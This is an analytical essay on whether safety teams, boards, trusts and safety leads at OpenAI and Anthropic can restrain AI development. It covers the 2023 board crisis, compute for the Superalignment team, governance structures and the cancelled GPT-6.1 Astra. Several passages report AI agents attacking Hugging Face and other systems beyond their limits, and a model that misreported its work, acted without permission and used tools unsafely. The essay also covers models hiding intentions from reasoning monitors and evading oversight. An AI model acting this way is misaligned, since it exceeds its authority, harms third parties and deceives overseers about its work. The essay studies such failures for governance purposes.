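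Much of the team's apparent value comes from the high starting risk. If ten people removed a tenth of a 75% risk, they would lower it by 7.5 percentage points, or an average of 0.75 points each. That is more than ten times the effect of the illustrative researcher in the previous section, and far more than the 0.1 points of risk she might add by working at the company. If the starting risk were 5%, removing a tenth would lower it by 0.05 points per person, which an added 0.1 points would outweigh. People who share Greenblatt's pessimism therefore have much more reason than others to want a small team inside every careless company.

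### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team began with far more support than Shlegeris gives his ten people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over that period. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work.

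OpenAI's promise was loosely worded. It covered only computing power "secured to date", meaning by July 2023, so the effort's share would shrink as the company bought more. The promise was also for work on the problem as a whole, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

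About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

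Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker*, whom Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

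On the loosest reading of the promise, 1% or 2% in the first year didn't break it. But if OpenAI had planned to make up the difference later, Murati would have had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic.

The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling AI smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

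The team had also lost Sutskever, its most powerful member. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of computing power. Five of them said the team's problems getting computing power worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, though another said the problems had existed from the start.

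In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned a few days later. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and had finally reached a breaking point. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

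Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to put much more of the effort into testing models under development than into theoretical ways of making future models safe. Leike therefore disagreed with them about which safety work to do, as well as how much.

This history makes Shlegeris's 3% look optimistic. A team of about 25 people with a public promise from the company and, at first, a co-founder in charge got 1% to 2%. Ten people with none of those advantages would probably get less, and Shah's 0.3% may be closer. The history also supports the point about political skill, because the team's capable researchers couldn't replace the one person who could win arguments over resources.

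The Superalignment team's experience is weaker evidence about safety measures that need few resources. The team's plan required huge amounts of computing power, and it was preparing for AI that didn't yet exist. The ten people in Shlegeris's scenario would be trying to contain the AI their company already had, using measures that fit their limited resources.

The team may also have done some harm, which an insider would miss by looking only at its research. Leike told the *New Yorker* that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, it helped OpenAI keep researchers who might otherwise have left over safety, even though most of the promised computing power never arrived.

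### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that this might be better than keeping them apart, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can learn what those people are doing and design safeguards that suit their work. But they depend on managers who have other goals.

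Many of OpenAI's safety researchers have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) remained. Altman attributed the departures to his "vibes" not fitting with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Shlegeris says that most of the people he has spoken to who left AI companies because the companies weren't cautious enough found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere, though he usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff.

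In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after two years in the post. News of the changes broke the day before the agents began attacking Hugging Face, though nothing suggests that the reorganisation caused the attack.

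Other senior people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at OpenAI for less than a year.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this and said it still had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical dangers, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one kind of danger. She worries that no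 single team now assesses all the dangers together. July's attack combined hacking skill with a readiness to ignore limits, so it would not have fallen neatly within any one leader's area.

Yet OpenAI was also shifting resources towards safety that summer, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Several of the people who had led its safety work had left just before the extra resources arrived.

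### Measures that OpenAI has adopted

Clear public examples of a small team persuading an indifferent company to adopt a safety measure are hard to find. The closest recent case is OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, March 2026) describes a system that reviews the agents' work after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. This is almost exactly what Shah thought a small team might manage. But it is unclear whether a few employees pushed for the system or senior managers ordered it, so the case shows that a company will accept a measure that inconveniences few people, but not that ten people could have gotten it adopted.

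The monitoring also had gaps, which the Hugging Face attack exposed. Four weeks after admitting its part in the attack, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning. The new system is supposed to alert people within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If those models take up even 5% of the company's computing power, monitoring them uses 1% of the total, which could be all the computing power a small team has. Only the company's leaders could have provided that much, and they did so after a highly public failure. The monitoring may still miss things. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 finding that a model that knows it is being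 watched can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning.

OpenAI already had a working monitor to build on when its leaders decided to spend the money. A small team might do a lot of good by designing and testing safeguards that its company won't yet pay for, because leaders who later want a safeguard quickly can use only what is ready.

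## When boards and trusts can use their legal powers

A small safety team can do only what its colleagues will tolerate, but a company's directors have a legal right to make decisions, including dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed theirs in November 2023. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had left the board.

### Formal and real authority

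Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that people with formal authority (the right to decide) often lack real authority (control over what happens) because their subordinates are better informed. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

In their model, a subordinate (the agent) looks for projects and proposes one to his boss (the principal). Both spend effort finding out what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. If neither succeeds, they do nothing. Let B be the value to the principal of her favourite project, and α the share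 of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

For example, suppose a board understands 20% of decisions well enough to choose for itself, management understands 90%, and α is 50%. The board then makes 20% of the decisions and management makes 72%, although only the board has formal authority. The board gets 56% of what it would get if every decision went its way. Doubling the board's knowledge to 40% would raise this to 67%. Appointing a chief executive who shares more of the board's aims, so that α is 70%, would help slightly more, raising it to about 70%.

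Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority from a principal to subordinates. A principal with too many matters to oversee has little time to learn about any of them. Urgent decisions leave no time to investigate, and company directors who wait for the documents to arrive usually have to rubber-stamp those decisions. Subordinates may also hold back information if they expect the principal to use it against them. Most of these conditions apply to a frontier lab's board, whose outside directors meet occasionally and oversee a company that releases new models every few months.

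In the model, the agent's favourite project always does the principal some good, so it makes sense for the principal to approve projects she can't judge. An AI company director worried about loss of control can't assume that, because the AI system her managers want to release might cause a catastrophe. She has a reason to refuse whenever she is unsure, but a board that refused everything it didn't understand would bring the company to a halt.

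### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design. A majority of the six directors could dismiss him.

On Friday 17 November, four of the directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim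 chief executive.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's finances, safety or security. Investors, who had learned of the dismissal at about the same time as the public, began pressing for Altman's return.

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power.

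On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Many of the signatories also stood to lose money. They had expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale went ahead after he came back.

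Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that it had agreed in principle to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined it. The departing directors got Altman to accept an outside investigation and kept him and Brockman off the board at first. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

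The directors gave their reasons much later. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. In 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, and that most of its evidence came from Murati. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The jury found against Musk.

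### Why the board lost

The directors had poor information. If Toner is right, they learned about the company's most important product only when the public did, and they depended on two of the chief executive's colleagues for evidence against him, both of whom then signed the letter demanding his return. This explanation implies that a board needs its own sources of information, such as direct access to researchers, its own staff, or outside testers who report to it.

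The directors also explained themselves badly. Staff and investors got one vague phrase, and no details followed for months. This was the easiest of the board's problems to fix. A board that expected to need its powers could prepare a written case in advance and decide how much of it to publish. But a better explanation might not have been enough. Some employees might have changed their minds on hearing that Altman had misled the board about safety procedures, but they would still have had shares to sell.

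Almost nobody at the company supported the directors, and even their first choice as interim chief executive wanted Altman back. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes his reinstatement to Microsoft and to OpenAI's "irreplaceable labor force". If that is right, directors should find out before they act whether the most important researchers would stay, and who could lead them. Asking is risky, though, because a chief executive who hears about it can organise his own support first.

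Finally, Microsoft was ready to hire everyone. Without its offer, employees who quit would have risked their salaries as well as their shares. The offer also removed the board's last resort, which was to let the company be destroyed. According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that this could be consistent with the company's mission. But if the staff had moved together to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same systems without a non-profit board over them. A board's power therefore depends partly on what other companies will do, and better legal drafting can't change that.

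Aghion and Tirole's basic model explains why the board went along with Altman for years, but not why it failed in the week it overruled him, because the model leaves out the possibility that subordinates quit. Aghion and Tirole note that quitting becomes relevant in a version of the model where the boss's preferred choice would leave the subordinate much worse off. OpenAI's employees were in that position, and they also had somewhere else to work.

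Nobody can say which of these explanations mattered most, because they all predict the same outcome and there was only one such week. But they suggest that the board would have needed several things to go differently.

The episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a specific danger, because the dispute was about honesty and trust. Shear said he had checked, before taking the job, that the directors had not removed Altman over any particular disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of the outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the dismissal arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. If a board could show its staff a test in which a model had tried to escape, it would be asking them to believe the test rather than to choose between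 the directors and a popular boss. Some employees would probably find that easier, but employees would still have money at stake, and rivals would still want to hire them.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman is still in charge, the directors who cared about safety have gone, and so have many of the researchers. Fried is right about the outcome but probably overstates how much of it the directors caused. Altman would still be in charge if they had never acted. Some of the researchers left over computing power and priorities, and at least some of those disputes began before the dismissal. But the directors certainly lost their seats, which they might have used later to oppose something more dangerous.

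### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. It owned about a quarter of the company when the change took effect.

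OpenAI needed the change to raise money, but it couldn't simply make it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities registered or operating in their states, and either could have gone to court to block the plan. They let it go ahead on conditions, including these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns.
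- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand safeguards, and it can halt the release of a model that the company's own rules would allow.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who were not also directors of the company.
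- OpenAI must warn Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

On paper, the committee's power is stronger than what the directors had in 2023. They could dismiss the chief executive, but had no separate, recognised procedure for stopping a single model. The committee can refuse one release without dismissing anyone, which gives staff much less reason to revolt. Two state governments have also signed on to the arrangement.

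But the power to halt a release wouldn't have covered the internal research model in the Hugging Face attack. The committee could have prevented the attack only by demanding better safeguards during training or testing, and to do that it would have needed to know what the agents were doing.

The committee's independence is also doubtful. Gioino reports that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company are supervising themselves. Fried says that Altman selected the current board. Fried is mainly worried about investors, and thinks the law constrains these directors no more than it did those of 2023, but he doesn't expect them to do "anything crazy" soon. That is hardly reassuring for anyone worried about loss of control, because the directors have wide powers but Altman has little reason to expect them to use those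 powers against him.

Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, also sits on the committee. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he should raise the chance that the committee understands what management presents to it. He seems unlikely to approve things out of loyalty. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, that his joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. But he is only one member of the committee, and his expertise gives him no extra formal authority if the others outvote him.

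### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021, and it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold special Class T shares, which pay nothing but entitle them to elect and remove some of the directors. Current trustees include Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve.

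The trust's power grew slowly. In late 2023 it chose one of five directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about the company's charter, quotes the clause that gave the trust its full powers by 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

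When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's customers and investors asked the company whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. "The LTBT could not remove the CEO or President", a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trustees had no power over staff and could only choose directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, still thought something like OpenAI's crisis could happen there.

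This indirect route makes a sudden crisis less likely, but it also weakens the trust. TIME pointed out that directors chosen by the trust would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board. They also have to consider shareholders' interests, however independent the trustees are. In an emergency, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, agree among themselves, persuade their directors or replace them, and then wait for a board vote.

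Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who helped design the trust, explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. Fried approves of this feature, which he calls a kill switch. Because investors could end the trust and remove its directors, he expects the trustees to back down whenever investors object strongly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the same feature as a reason to doubt the trust's power, since nobody has shown that the trust could act against shareholders who strongly opposed it.

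### What the stock market listings change

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was soon worth more than $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Before the listing, the company had changed who controls it.

The seven co-founders now jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters however many other shares exist, though they own about 10% of the company. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a majority of the seven decides how to use the share, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined. Public investors get one vote for each share they own.

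The board has seven seats. The trust alone fills three, and shareholders, in practice the founders, fill another three. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust also nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require its members to be independent directors, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's majority makes it a "controlled company".

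Suppose the trustees decided that the chief executive had to go, and the founders disagreed. The trustees could fill the trust's three seats with people who shared their view, but the three directors elected by the founders would presumably vote the other way. The seventh director would then decide, and the trust couldn't replace that director without the founders' agreement. So although the trust formally chooses a majority of the board, it can count on only three of the seven votes against united founders. Fried said the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is run, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). That seems right for an ordinary year, but the seventh seat could decide the outcome in a crisis like this one.

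Anthropic's staff have gained a formal role as well. Employees other than the founders can hold Class E shares, which carry votes on certain special matters and are allocated mostly according to how much of their stock employees have pledged to charity. Zvi, who analyzes the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees could therefore help defeat the trustees by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave before they could defeat the board in 2023. The same rule might protect the trust if the founders wanted to weaken it for commercial reasons and the employees refused to go along.

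The founders' control protects Anthropic from its new investors. A fund that wanted faster releases could not vote out the founders' directors, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation can defend such a decision in court more easily than ordinary directors can, but the law doesn't require them to make it. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against public benefit, and they are the people least likely to object that the company favors profit too much.

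Investors can also apply pressure without voting. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Zvi's count, and will need more. If a safety decision sent the share price down, raising that money would become harder and employees' savings would shrink. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, raised the opposite concern in the New York Times article that The Irish Times republished, saying the founders are "accountable to themselves". Their control makes it safer for the company to be cautious if they are as careful as they say, but the trustees have too few votes to correct them if they stop being careful.

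The trust should have much more say once most of the founders have left and the Class F share disappears. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board at once. But many people at Anthropic expect AI far more powerful than today's within a few years, when the founders will probably still be there.

OpenAI is reportedly considering a stock market listing in 2027. Fried told Gioino that if investors disliked its structure, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. OpenAI accepted that agreement's conditions to get a reorganisation it wanted badly. The attorneys general will have less to bargain with if they have already approved everything the company needs.

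### Powers nobody has used

Critics say that none of these bodies has ever publicly overruled management on a safety question that cost the company a significant amount of money. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a harsher judgement, that Anthropic's board and trust are weak, opaque and influenced by investors. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its choice of directors supports him. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and corporate finance chief, and neither is known mainly for AI safety work. But Narasimhan has spent years winning approval for medicines from strict regulators, which may be better preparation for rejecting a product than a career in machine learning.

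There are few counterexamples. OpenAI's board did overrule management at great cost in November 2023, but not over a safety question. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but there is no public evidence that the foundation or its committee ordered it. The best counterexample involves officials outside the company. In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI gave up a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. This change was costly, and it led to the conditions of October 2025. The attorneys general had real authority because OpenAI needed their consent and couldn't hire someone else to give it.

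An active board might also have stepped in on at least two occasions. Anthropic dropped a core commitment from its safety framework in early 2026, before the trust's appointees had a board majority, and no trustee or director objected in public. Later that year, OpenAI released a model after its safety testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the power to stop the release. Either it was satisfied by evidence the testers didn't have, it chose not to use its power, or it didn't know enough to try.

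But a power can work without anyone using it. Managers who expect a refusal may never propose something dangerous, so there is nothing to overrule. Fried uses this argument when he says that trustees will behave moderately because investors could remove them. It should also apply to managers, who would behave more carefully because trustees could replace directors.

Silence is also likely this soon, even from an effective trust. If such a trust publicly overruled management once every ten years on average, the chance of its doing nothing visible in the eight months after April 2026 would be about 93%, compared with 100% for a powerless trust. Eight quiet months therefore barely help to tell the two apart. The release that testers couldn't vouch for is more informative, because it was the kind of decision the committee exists to review.

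But the threat of board action deters managers only if they believe the board would find out, act and win. OpenAI's managers saw a board dismiss Altman and lose within a week, and the directors who replaced it know what happened to their predecessors. A threat to use the committee's narrower power over a single release is more believable than a threat to dismiss Altman, because using that power wouldn't give 700 employees a reason to leave.

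A board that uses a legal power can also show the other side how to get rid of it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) identifies only one earlier company, Ben & Jerry's, whose self-appointed guardians could override investors for a mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social aims. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts of Unilever and lawsuits followed. A year later Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli firm the permanent right to sell there, and it eventually spun off its ice cream business.

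That board was trying to keep a product out of a market permanently, so the owner only had to wait and find a way around it. A board that halts a dangerous model may need only a few months, long enough for staff to fix the fault or for regulators to look at the evidence. When OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive in 2023, their decision lasted five days. A safety committee could make its decision last longer if it had written down its reasons, had the support of some senior researchers, and was stopping a model rather than removing a chief executive.

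## When safety leads can stop a model

A board committee can halt a release only if somebody tells it that something is wrong. Safety leads are best placed to do so, since their teams test each model before the company uses or sells it. They can do more than warn others only if they hold stop authority, the power of a named person or body to halt a model's training, internal use or release.

### Advice, tests and vetoes

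Safety staff with the least power can only give advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, but management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Companies can also easily reassign their advisers. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned the head of its Preparedness team, and his successor stepped down within a year, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports. OpenAI then consolidated governance of this work under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve for one year. The company says this balances experience with fresh perspectives, but a year is a short time to build the influence needed to oppose a launch.

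Safety staff have a stronger case for stopping a model when the company has committed to a written test before anybody knows which model will fail it. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, must also have them during development. A safety lead can then argue about a measurement, which is easier than arguing about how cautious the company should be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all three of the company policies it compared.

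OpenAI's version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. A safety lead whose model has just failed those requirements may therefore also have to argue about a competitor's model.

A veto held by a named person is stronger still. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review each frontier training run and that any one of them be able to block it. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, lists the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and some ordinary technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management.

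Several people with vetoes will stop more dangerous runs than one person will, but only if they judge independently. Suppose each of three managers would refuse a dangerous run 30% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three read the same document and react the same way, the chance stays at 30%. At OpenAI, the chance may be closer to the lower figure. Its safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, so a head of safety who blocks a run may be blocking her own manager.

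### Why a check at release comes too late

A veto over releases doesn't cover a model that the company never releases, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An AI system can escape control as soon as it is capable enough and has access to important computers. Companies often create both conditions during training and internal use, sometimes with fewer safeguards than they apply to customers' use.

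Internal use can also reveal faults that earlier tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. A limited group of staff used it and saw failures that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Because a model like this could have passed every test that existed when staff began using it, somebody needs the power to stop a model in use as well as to refuse it at the start.

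Formal rules have been slow to cover internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines the models it covers using Californian and European law, applies to models released outside the company. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model will get around human oversight.

Timing also affects how hard it is to persuade a company to stop a model. Cancelling a training run before it starts disappoints only a few researchers, but the safety lead has no model to test and can offer only predictions. Just before release there is plenty of evidence, but by then the company has spent the money and told customers to expect a release.

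### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed to reporters that it had scrapped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story before the company's confirmation, which Cyprus Mail carried.

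The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work. She added that this bar is extremely high for anything OpenAI releases to users.

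Both faults are directly relevant to loss of control. People can correct an AI agent only if they know what it has done, and a limit on its authority is useless if the agent treats it as optional.

The decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it often shows new products. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected this to hurt OpenAI and noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Zvi thought the decision left Anthropic, which had just released Claude Opus 5.5, in a strong position.

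But OpenAI gave up less than it would have by cancelling a flagship. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers still had a new model to use. OpenAI also kept the base model, the most expensive part, and continued to work on it internally. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it will look for the root cause of the faults and then use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, with further training that rewards the right behaviour.

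### Why OpenAI held it back

Jain and her colleagues may have persuaded the company. The *Journal*'s report, which Zvi quotes, says that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain explained the decision to the press. Other events that autumn make it doubtful that OpenAI's safety staff usually got their way. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers within days of the Astra decision. The company said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals, according to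 Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

Altman gave CNBC a more ordinary reason, calling the decision "normal course" because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Jain's comments in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) partly fit this. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up whenever a task gets difficult. An assistant that misreports its work is a bad product even for a customer who has never heard of loss of control, so a company with no safety team might have held it back too. If product quality was the main reason, OpenAI would be much less willing to hold back a model whose dangers its customers couldn't see.

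Public pressure was also intense. By late September OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Australia's public health insurance system and posted users' images on photo-sharing sites, among other incidents. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, Florida's attorney general said he was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Yet pressure had not stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra after the Hugging Face attack, with a warning that the model could sometimes evade human oversight. As Jackson points out, the UK's AI Security Institute later found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

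Some people will suspect a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson expected this suspicion and answered that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

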